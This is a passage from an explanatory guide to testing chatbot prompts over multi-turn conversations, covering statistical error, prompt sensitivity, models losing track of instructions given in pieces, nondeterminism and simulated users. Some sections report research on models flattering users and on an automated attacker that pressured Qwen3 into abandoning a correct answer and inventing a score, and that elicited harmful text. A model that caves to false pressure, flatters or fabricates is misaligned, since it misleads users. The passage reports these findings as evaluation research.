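Testing both prompts on the same stored conversations reduces the number of runs needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference in results on each question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. If the two prompts' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 225 stored conversations are enough to replace the 430 runs per prompt. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise in a test. Doing so changes the behaviour being tested,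 and may only replace the noise with larger differences between questions.

### Why ten replies are not ten tests

All these figures apply to independent runs, but replies in the same conversation go to the same cook and share much of their context, so they tend to pass or fail together.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar results from the same conversation are. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between conversations. It is 0 if the bot's chance of passing is the same in every conversation, and 1 if the bot always passes in some conversations and always fails in the others.

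Suppose each reply's result has variance v, and any two results from the same conversation have correlation ρ. The average over a conversation's m replies then has variance (v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], because the variance of their sum includes m variances of v and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv. The bracketed factor is the design effect. For 20 conversations of 10 replies with ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 replies therefore give about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the confidence interval is nearly twice as wide as it would be for 200 independent replies.

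Making the conversations longer hardly helps. At ρ = 0.3, a conversation of any length is worth at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent replies, so 20 conversations are worth at most 67. Spreading the same 200 replies over 40 conversations of five replies each makes them worth about 91.

ρ depends on the bot and the check, so the author has to estimate it from test results. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 202 real chatbot conversations, looking for links between measurements of each turn and labels for manipulative behaviour. Of 65 links that were significant when turns were treated as independent, 46% were no longer significant after a correction for dependence. But the data came from only four users, one of whom supplied 79%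 of the turns, and the same correction changed few or no results on three public collections of conversations.

Repeated verdicts from a model grader have the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings on one benchmark. A grader that misreads "buttermilk" once will probably misread it again.

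To avoid an overconfident interval, the author can resample whole conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots use stored facts about their users, does this with groups of replies to the same test question. For the recipe bot, the author would draw 20 conversations at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keep every reply in each, and recalculate the pass rate. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the pass rates form the interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary resampling also gives overconfident intervals on small tests, so 20 conversations may be too few. A simpler approach is to record one result per conversation, such as whether the bot kept the rule throughout, and calculate the Wilson interval from those results.

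Dependence also changes the earlier figure of 55%. Suppose the average pass rate is still 98%, but each conversation has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution that makes ρ equal 0.3. Then about 88% of 30-reply conversations have no failures, and the remaining 12% average nearly five failures each.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from bad scoring

If a scoring program wrongly fails replies that contain the word "buttermilk", a prompt that leads the bot to use that word will score lower than one that doesn't, even if the bot behaves equally well with both. Some researchers think crude scoring like this causes much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording.

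In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as their colons, spacing and capital letters. This moved the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points on the same task. The typical effect was much smaller, with a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten formats across 53 tasks. The tasks were mostly classification questions with a few worked examples, scored mainly by which permitted answer the model assigned the highest probability. The results show that formatting could matter a great deal to models of that time, but the study did not test conversations.

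Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. On a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the score came from the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a model grader compared Gemma-2's answers with the correct ones. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave about as stable a score as the model grader, so a program can grade well if it accepts different ways of writing the right answer.

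But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under all twelve templates or wrong under all of them. For the other 27%, it was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling. These changes can cancel out in a benchmark average, but they matter to a user who gets only one reply. The study measured correct answers to single questions, so it can't show whether rewording an instruction changes how long a chatbot follows it.

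Model graders also use prompts, which can add sensitivity back into the measurement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats changes in a grader's verdict after a harmless rewording as a sign that the verdict depends partly on the grading prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a grader can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a tester has to separate that noise from the effect of wording. Hua and colleagues checked their results with a second grading model and with people, so the grader's quirks are unlikely to explain their main finding.

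Vague prompts may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), when a prompt doesn't list the permitted labels, models often answer in an unexpected form that the scoring program can't read. Clear instructions raised accuracy and reduced the variation between prompts. When the scoring program can't read the answers, both the prompt and the scoring need fixing.

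PersistBench uses a setup closer to a real chatbot's. It puts facts about a user into the system prompt and checks whether the model uses them in unrelated answers or flatters the user's beliefs. Pulipaka and colleagues replaced their system prompt, which was based on ChatGPT's, with versions modelled on Gemini's and Claude's, and found no systematic effect across five models. GPT-5.2 flattered the user on 58% of the flattery questions under each of the three prompts. But each test used only 50 questions, too few to rule out moderate effects on a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misused irrelevant facts in 38% of cases under two of the prompts and 50% under the third.

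Those prompts were general-purpose, and none included instructions aimed at the failures. When Pulipaka and colleagues added guidance on when to use the stored facts, failure rates did change, mostly for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. So the recipe bot's author can probably worry less about the prompt's general style than about whether it states the one-ingredient rule.

PersistBench also tested the effect of earlier messages by placing its questions at the end of conversations with three to five user messages. The rates of flattery and misuse of irrelevant facts stayed broadly similar. But on questions where the model should have used what it knew about the user, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 26% to 46% when the earlier messages led naturally up to the question. Swapping its system prompt had raised that rate to 34% at most. Fifty questions are too few to measure the difference precisely,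 but a few earlier messages seem to have affected this behaviour more than a different general-purpose prompt did.

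## Tracing how early replies change the rest of a conversation

Because a chatbot's replies become part of its later input, a chance difference in the first one can change the rest of the conversation.

Suppose a cook writes "Hi, can we make pancakes?" The recipe bot usually says hello, asks for 200 grams of flour and waits. Now and then it says hello and lists 200 grams of flour, two eggs and 300 millilitres of milk. Either way, the cook types "got it".

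After the first version, "got it" can only mean the flour, and the bot's input contains one example of giving a single ingredient. After the second, "got it" could mean that the flour is in the bowl or that everything is on the counter, and the example is a list. The bot might tell the cook to whisk it all together. The slip then changes the cook's messages too, because a cook who has measured only the flour will ask about the eggs, a question that wouldn't have come up in the first chat.

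How long the damage lasts depends on how much the older replies matter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the bot keeps its rule 97% of the time after a reply that kept it and 60% of the time after a reply that broke it. If only the latest reply matters, breaking the rule in the first reply makes little difference by the fifth. The effect lasts much longer if all earlier replies count equally, with the pass rate rising steadily from 60% when none of them kept the rule to 97% when all of them did.

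| Reply | Latest reply matters, good start | Latest reply matters, bad start | All replies matter, good start | All replies matter, bad start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 97% | 60% | 97% | 60% |
| Fifth | 95% | 93% | 96% | 79% |
| Tenth | 95% | 95% | 96% | 85% |

A real model probably does something messier than either.

### One task in five pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that models do well when a single message contains everything, and gave the models the same tasks piece by piece. Much of the later research on this problem builds on that experiment.

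One of them is a school maths problem. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and Hayashi split the problem into five pieces, called shards. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

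A model that answers before the melting comes up will probably say three hours. It may then add 1.2 hours to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in that time, and answer 4.2 hours. That is still too short, because more snowballs melt during the extra time.

In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini played the user. Each message revealed at most one piece of the request, which GPT-4o-mini chose to fit the conversation and reworded. The model under test had no warning that the request would arrive in pieces. The researchers' software scored each answer the model proposed, and the conversation ended with the first correct answer or when the pieces ran out, so a model could get several attempts at a problem. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand and found simulation errors that hurt the model in fewer than 2% of them, though a simulated user is still more orderly than most people.

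They used five kinds of conversation:

| Name | What the user sends |
| --- | --- |
| FULL | The original instruction in one message |
| CONCAT | All the pieces as a bulleted list in one message |
| SHARDED | One piece per message |
| RECAP | The same as SHARDED, then a last message restating every piece |
| SNOWBALL | One new piece per message, with all the earlier pieces repeated |

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, choosing commands for software tools, solving maths problems, writing captions for tables and summarising about twenty documents. Laban and Hayashi ran all 600 instructions ten times each as FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED on 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. This produced more than 200,000 conversations. They tried RECAP and SNOWBALL separately on two models.

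Average performance fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. Every model did worse on every task, and the percentage losses averaged 39%. Some drops were much larger than others. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95.4% to 33.3% on tool commands, but only from 78.0% to 65.6% on Python functions.

CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of the FULL scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The number of pieces didn't matter much either. In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already performed worse when the instruction came in two pieces.

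Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse when the user sent a German document two sentences at a time than when the user sent it whole, presumably because new sentences don't change the translation of the old ones. Handing out ingredients is mostly similar, since each step stands alone. But if a cook mentions at step six that a guest can't eat eggs, the recipe changes, and quantities and instructions in the bot's earlier replies may no longer apply.

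### Best runs and worst runs

Laban and Hayashi wanted to know whether the models had become unable to do the tasks or just less consistent. For each instruction, they took the scores from the ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, and calculated

aptitude A = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile.

Aptitude is roughly how well a model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs on the same task. Both measures were then averaged over the instructions.

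Giving instructions in pieces (SHARDED) instead of all at once (FULL) lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. The better models were also more consistent when given full instructions, but all the models were about equally unreliable when given instructions in pieces.

These numbers can make the problem look more like pure inconsistency than it is, because answers on four of the six tasks are scored either 100 (right) or 0 (wrong). On such a task, a model that succeeds in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that succeeds in only two. A small loss of aptitude therefore shows that the models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time, but not how often.

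Unreliability is useful because it distinguishes the two recipe bots that each pass 80% of the time. It is high for the bot that has the same chance of passing in every context and zero for the bot that always fails in the same contexts.

### Explanations for the loss

Laban and Hayashi suggest four causes. The models attempted complete answers too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too much on those attempts, and their answers grew longer as they tried to adapt them. They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to the middle ones. Finally, they wrote too much, which introduced further assumptions. Two models that reasoned before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost like the others, and their replies were about a third longer.

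Repeating the user's messages recovered only part of the lost performance, which suggests that overlooking some of them wasn't the models' only problem. RECAP raised GPT-4o from 59.1% to 76.6%, about halfway back to its 93.0% with full instructions, while SNOWBALL raised it only to 65.3%. GPT-4o-mini went from 50.4% to 66.5% with RECAP and 61.8% with SNOWBALL, against 86.8% with full instructions. RECAP did better, but it's hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Both methods also leave the model's earlier replies in the conversation, along with any wrong assumptions in them.

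In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) propose another cause: a plain transcript doesn't mark which messages contain important requirements. When they labelled each user message with an estimate of its relevance, average scores rose for all three models tested on all three tasks. The gain is only modest evidence for this explanation, because the method also changed the system prompt and sometimes added a second attempt, and the models were all from 2024 or 2025.

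### What has happened on newer models

Later models can still do much worse when instructions arrive in pieces over several turns. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the four right-or-wrong tasks with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2's average score fell from about 91% with full instructions to 48.5% with the pieces. The score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

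Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found more mixed results with GPT 5.5. On maths problems, revealing details gradually lowered its accuracy only from 99% to 96%. Changing two details partway through lowered it to 97%, and switching twice to a different but related task lowered it to 87.5%. Two of each kind of change in one conversation lowered it to 80.5%. On a web-research test, gradual revealing alone lowered GPT 5.5's score much more, from 65% to 46%.

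The maths result is weak evidence of progress, because GPT-5.1 also did well, falling only from 98% to 97%. The newer GPT-5.2 lost 25 points on problems from the same collection in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so the set-up must explain much of the difference. Tack and colleagues held back details for only two later messages and used mostly scripted user messages. They also ran the models at their default reasoning settings, whereas GPT-5.2 may have reasoned less or not at all in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Neither study covers GPT-6, which is newer.

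Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the same two measures to chatbots that search a collection of documents before answering, as a recipe bot might look up dishes in a database. In 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, answer quality fell by 11.7% and unreliability rose by 47% when the question arrived in pieces, while the best runs stayed fairly stable.

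Some of that loss had nothing to do with earlier replies. Rewording a question as a series of conversational clues made certain search methods find worse documents, even when all the clues came in one message. In other cases, the system found the right documents but the model still failed to put the answer together. Repeating the user's earlier messages nearly removed the loss for some search methods, but never did so for the models that Laban and Hayashi tested without search.

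### Is the user at fault?

Liu and colleagues think the real problem is unclear intent. Training rewards a model for being helpful, so when a request is incomplete, it makes sense for the model to guess what a typical user would want. If the guess is wrong and the user adds another detail without correcting it, the model may treat that as approval of the guess. They argue that bigger models and better training can't solve this alone, because these only improve the model's guesses about what the average user means.

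Some of this is persuasive. A cook who reads a list of three ingredients and answers "got it" gives the bot little reason to think the list was a mistake. The simulated users in these experiments were similarly passive and didn't correct wrong assumptions.

But by the last message of the snowball conversation, the user has supplied everything needed to solve the problem, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one list. Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, following rules drawn from a few earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%, which also suggests that most of the intent was already in the transcript. One rule was to collect details only from the user's messages, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples".

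*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft, contains a more direct test. GPT-5.4 mini solved 56.1% of 107 database problems when a simulated user revealed them in pieces. The model solved 69.2% when the software removed its earlier replies. The user was no clearer in the second case, so the model's earlier replies must have caused at least part of the loss.

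Training can help too. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait until the request is complete, then answer as if it had arrived in a single message. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 71.7% on instructions given in pieces. Unclear requests probably do lead to the first wrong guess, but a model's tendency to build on its own guesses can make the error last, and training can change that tendency.

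### How a reply does its damage

The harm seems to come from a few passages. The same study, which covered relatives of GPT-5.4 mini and other models, tested 111 passages from the model's side of 30 conversations by generating the final reply many times with and without each passage. On average, removing a passage made almost no difference to accuracy. Removing 16 of them changed accuracy by at least 25 percentage points in one direction or the other, while chance alone would produce about nine changes that large.

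A wrong passage can also mislead a second model that is supposed to check the first. The researchers had a separate model write out what the user wanted, then gave the result to the chatbot. On a set of difficult maths problems, the chatbot solved 80% when this helper read only the user's messages. When the helper also saw the chatbot's replies, the figure fell to 40%, below the 60% the chatbot solved with no help. Telling the helper to rely only on the user's requirements didn't close the gap. These were single runs on few problems, but they give reason to worry about model graders, which usually also read the chatbot's side of the transcript.

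Deleting all the old replies doesn't always work. In a test where the chatbot used diagnostic tools to handle customer-service calls, scores fell to zero because the results of its checks were recorded only in its own messages. The recipe bot would have a similar problem with "got it".

The experiments so far mostly used artificial tasks, but *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) looked at real chats between people and AI models. In one example, a user had received code for plotting data with a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE. The model's new code kept a distance setting meant for UMAP, which caused a bug. Without its previous reply in the input, the model wrote correct code.

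Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate replies in 150 real conversations, then used a second model to check for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. It found them in 14.3% of the replies and 39.3% of the conversations. The most common kind was sticking to an earlier interpretation after the user had asked for something else. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length and generated the flagged replies again, every case of the three main kinds of error disappeared.

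This shows that length alone wasn't the cause, but the result is less impressive than it sounds because removing the old replies leaves hardly anything to carry over. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the original history.

A medical study shows how easily we can overestimate the effect. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 threads from a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer patients' questions. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 of these threads in order, and GPT-4o graded each answer against the physician's.

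All five models got worse as the threads went on. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3. The models were also more likely to answer incorrectly after a wrong answer than after a correct one. GPT-5's error rate was 6.3% after a correct answer and 38.6% after a wrong one, a ratio of 6.1. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 1.9 to 4.2.

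Some threads are harder than others, and this alone would make errors cluster, even if one mistake didn't cause the next. To test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians' answers and asked the follow-up questions again. If the models' own mistakes were the main problem, scores should have recovered. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved on the third question, by 3.6 points, but GPT-5 dropped from 59.0 to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also got worse, and the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash was unclear.

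Most of the decline therefore seems to come from harder follow-up questions. GPT-5 even did better with its own earlier replies than with the physicians' answers, perhaps partly because the physicians wrote about 62 words per answer and GPT-5 wrote 386. A model that imitates the shorter style may leave out warnings that the grader looks for. The patients had also written their follow-ups in response to the physicians, so in the original test they were sometimes reacting to things the model hadn't said. That could have lowered the original scores, which makes it more surprising that most models did no better with the physicians' answers.

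### Why temperature zero doesn't prevent this

Lowering the temperature reduces the randomness that may start these divergences, but it helps less in conversations than with single messages. When Laban and Hayashi lowered GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0, its unreliability with full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. With instructions in pieces and the simulated user still at a temperature of 1, it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 49.8 to 51.0. Even with both the user and the model at zero, unreliability stayed at about 30 for both models.

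Even at temperature zero, rounding differences can change a reply. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ and 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A language model does an enormous number of additions for each word piece it generates. If two pieces are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

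In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order usually changes between two identical requests because the load on the server varies. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its conclusion that the load changes how many requests the server processes together. The size of this group affects how the server carries out the sums, so the reply a cook gets can depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. The company argued that a common earlier explanation, that parallel parts of the processor finish at unpredictable times, is usually not the reason.

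The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, for 1,000 replies to the same prompt at temperature zero. The lab got 80 different texts, according to *The Unseen Variable*, a blog post about the work. After the lab changed the arithmetic so that the size of the group no longer affected the replies, all 1,000 were identical.

This approach slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with the same approach in SGLang, a program for running open models, compared with 61.5% for the lab's own version. This option is mainly for developers who run a model themselves. It makes failures much easier to reproduce, but it doesn't improve the replies. If the recipe bot's fixed answer to "Hi, can we make pancakes?" were the list of three ingredients, every cook who typed exactly that would get the same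 list.

### What a test on first messages misses

Suppose the recipe bot's author tests the prompt on many opening messages and finds that 95% of the replies keep the rule. These are all first replies, written with no earlier replies to build on, so the test measures how often the bot breaks the rule at the start of a conversation but not what it does after that.

Two bots with the same 95% can behave very differently afterwards. Suppose both keep the rule 97% of the time after a reply that kept it, but after a reply that broke it, one keeps the rule 90% of the time and the other 20%. If only the latest reply matters, the first bot will keep the rule in about 97% of its replies over a long chat, and the second in about 87%. Once the second bot breaks the rule, it takes five replies on average to return to giving one ingredient at a time, and the cook may have the whole recipe by then.

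To measure this directly, the author can copy a real bad reply from an earlier test into the conversation, such as the list of flour, eggs and milk, add the cook's "got it", and sample the next reply many times. The author can then repeat the test with a good first reply and compare the pass rates. The cook's message should be the same in both versions, because a harder question after the bad reply would make the bot look worse at recovering than it is. If the pass rate is much lower after the list, a better greeting won't be enough, and the prompt also needs to work in conversations that have already gone wrong.

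## Choosing the conversations to test on

The pass rate R(s) is an average over the conversations that users will have, which an author can't collect before the bot is in use. The author needs a substitute sample, and it has to include more than opening messages. It can come from four sources, each of which leaves something out.

| Source | How it works | Main cost | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
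| Replay | The new prompt writes the next reply to a stored conversation | Collecting and sorting transcripts | The conversation the new prompt would have led to |
| Fixed script | The author writes the user's messages in advance | The author's time | Users' reactions, and anything the author didn't think of |
| Simulated user | A language model plays the user | Model fees, and checking the simulator against people | Vagueness, impatience and mistakes |
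| Real people | Testers chat with the bot | Recruiting and pay | Rare situations, and people unlike the testers |

### Replaying stored conversations

BotDesigner's retry function was a form of replay. Stored conversations contain things that people rarely think to invent, such as a cook who leaves for forty minutes and comes back with "where were we".

In a replayed conversation, the bot's earlier turns come from the old prompt, so the replay doesn't show the conversation that the new prompt would have led to. Suppose the old prompt let the bot list flour, eggs and milk together, and the cook then asked whether the eggs go in before the milk. With the new prompt, the bot would have asked only for flour, and the cook wouldn't have known about the eggs yet. The replay does show how the bot responds to a bad history with the new prompt, but that history may hardly ever occur once the new prompt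 is in use.

This can rank two prompts in the wrong order. In the following made-up example, only the latest reply affects the next one. The old prompt broke the one-ingredient rule in half of its replies, so half of the stored histories end with a bad reply.

| | Pass rate after a good reply | Pass rate after a bad reply | Replay | New conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A | 98% | 60% | 79% | 97% |
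| Prompt B | 90% | 80% | 85% | 89% |

The replay score is the plain average of the first two columns. In a long new conversation, the pass rate settles at b / (1 − a + b), where a is the pass rate after a good reply and b is the pass rate after a bad one. Prompt A often fails after a bad reply but rarely produces one, so it does better in use and worse in the replay. An author can avoid being misled by reporting the two kinds of history separately and running some conversations from the start.

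*EUDAIMONIA*, the benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, now includes a replay of real conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them in return for free access. From WildChat's 3.2 million user messages, the researchers kept 322 opening messages that tended to provoke bad replies, then added 647 rewritten ones. They also kept 229 conversations of two to five exchanges in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine and a later one wasn't. At each point in these conversations, the model under test reads the real messages so far, including ChatGPT's replies, and writes its own next reply.

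Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, had the lowest violation rate on both tests, breaking at least one requirement on 32% of the opening messages and in 39% of the conversations. All 15 models that took both tests did worse on the conversations. But each conversation gave a model several chances to fail, and the researchers had picked conversations in which ChatGPT went wrong later on, so the gap doesn't show that longer chats make models behave worse.

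The order of the models is more informative. Their rankings on opening messages and on conversations had a correlation of 0.73, so the first predicted much of the second. But Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening messages and 14th on conversations, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech much more often in conversations. Some of that could be imitation of ChatGPT, which wrote the earlier replies. Having Claude write every reply would help to settle this, but a replay doesn't allow it.

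### Which features to vary

The mix of topics can change which model looks better. Almost half of EUDAIMONIA's real opening messages are small talk, while the largest group of rewritten ones is about personal development. GPT-4o violated 34.8% of the checks on the real messages and 42.2% on the rewritten ones, compared with 36.8% and 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Testing only on the real messages would have slightly favored GPT-4o, although the rewriting itself may also have contributed to the difference between the two sets.

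An unrelated task earlier in a conversation can also affect the answer to a question. In a 2023 experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, researchers placed a request for a poem, story, satire or opinion piece, along with a finished reply, before questions about the model's views. After a story, text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, agreed more often with duty-based ethics, the view that an act is right if it follows a moral rule, whatever its consequences. The older text-davinci-001 agreed less often. On many of the nine traits tested, the average hardly changed, though answers to individual questions could still change. These models are long out of date, but the opposite results for two related models are a good reason to test the effect of context on the model one uses.

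Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such shifts inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and also respond as its ordinary assistant self. In both cases they recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. The difference between the assistant's average activations and the characters' gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

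The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept a model near its default, while emotional disclosures, demands that it reflect on its own nature and requests for a particular author's voice moved it away.

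The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had changed since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, although that message depends on the conversation. This suggests that a tester may be able to expose a shift with a single unusual message in an otherwise ordinary conversation.

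Cooks mostly ask practical questions, so the recipe bot should usually stay near its default. A better test is a cook who wants the recipe in a pirate's voice, or one who starts talking about their late mother while making her pancakes. The study doesn't show that the bot would forget its one-ingredient rule in such conversations. The models it tested had no system prompt in them, and the researchers measured character, which is only loosely related to any particular rule. In a separate test, they asked a model to play a role and then gave it a harmful request. How far the first reply was from the default correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the second reply was harmful.

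For the recipe bot, an author might vary five features:

| Feature | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Topic | Pancakes, bread, a dish with raw chicken, a meal for someone with an allergy |
| Task | Following the steps, replacing an ingredient, doubling the recipe, planning a menu |
| Length | Two, six or twelve exchanges |
| Tone | Friendly, terse, annoyed, upset |
| Skill | A beginner who doesn't know what "fold in" means, or an expert who skips ahead |

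These values allow 384 combinations, but the author doesn't need all of them. With 24 conversations, each topic, task and tone can appear six times, each length eight times and each skill level twelve times. The author should also vary which features appear together, because if every annoyed cook is baking bread, the author can't tell whether a failure is due to the mood or the bread.

### Scripts, and messages that adapt to the bot

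Stored conversations may not include an upset expert who wants to double a bread recipe, so the prompt's author has to write that conversation. A fixed script of user messages works best when the messages make sense after almost any reply from the bot. "Got it" nearly always does, but "the eggs are in too" doesn't if the bot hasn't mentioned eggs.

Fixed scripts also go out of date. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 73 scripts from a 2024 benchmark that test whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user wrongly objects. Mistral 7B, an older model, failed about a fifth of the time. Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3 never failed, and a third size of Qwen3 failed once.

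The researchers then trained a small model to write the user's messages, rewarding it whenever the model under test gave in. After a few thousand attempts, it could make the three models that had passed every script fail 44% to 52% of the time. In one conversation, Qwen3 8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open and stood by that when the user doubted it. The user then claimed it had already admitted its mistake and insisted that Alexander Zverev had won. Qwen3 apologised and made up a score for Zverev's victory.

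Across five models, the search succeeded in 45% of attempts on this task, 19% on a test of whether the model remembers a user's preferences, and 77% on getting it to produce harmful text. These averages use the better of two versions of the search for each model. On the memory task, fixed scripts made three of the five models fail 35% to 40% of the time, while the search made them fail only 20% to 25% of the time. This is at odds with the paper's contrast between the search and fixed tests, which it says find few or no failures. The comparison used only 20 scripts, but the memory task is the one most like the recipe bot's work, since some of the bot's users mention dietary restrictions early and the model has to respect them later.

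The search also tends to settle on one pattern that works. On the first task, the pattern was an indignant message that began "Wait a minute" and then claimed that the model had just contradicted itself. The search can therefore expose a serious weakness and miss several others, and its success rate does not measure how often ordinary users would see a failure.

The recipe bot's author can adapt to the bot's replies without training anything. After each reply, the author writes the message that seems most likely to make the bot break the rule, and saves the conversations where it does as new scripts. These scripts will catch the same weakness if it comes back, but probably not a different one that replaces it.

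### How realistic simulated users are

A simulated user can hold hundreds of conversations overnight. The question for a tester is whether the bot would do equally well with people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people. It uses τ-bench, a test in which a chatbot handles requests from airline passengers and online shoppers, looking up records and changing them where company policy allows. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers also had people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and used GPT-5.2 as the chatbot throughout.

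The chatbot completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give their details at the start and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. With the recipe bot, where a person would type "k", a simulated cook might write "Great, I've added 200 grams of flour to a large bowl! What's next?"

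Zhou and colleagues also combined measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into a score out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. Telling GPT-5-mini how people behave made some of its habits as a simulator more human and others less so, and its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

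The success rates may be inaccurate, because τ-bench checks only whether the final records match an expected result. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. But τ-bench applied the same check to conversations with people and with simulated users, so its mistakes don't obviously explain the gap in success rates between the two.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator also affects the success rate. The study kept GPT-4o as the chatbot on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who switched simulators between two tests of a prompt could easily mistake that difference of about 9 percentage points for an improvement in the prompt.

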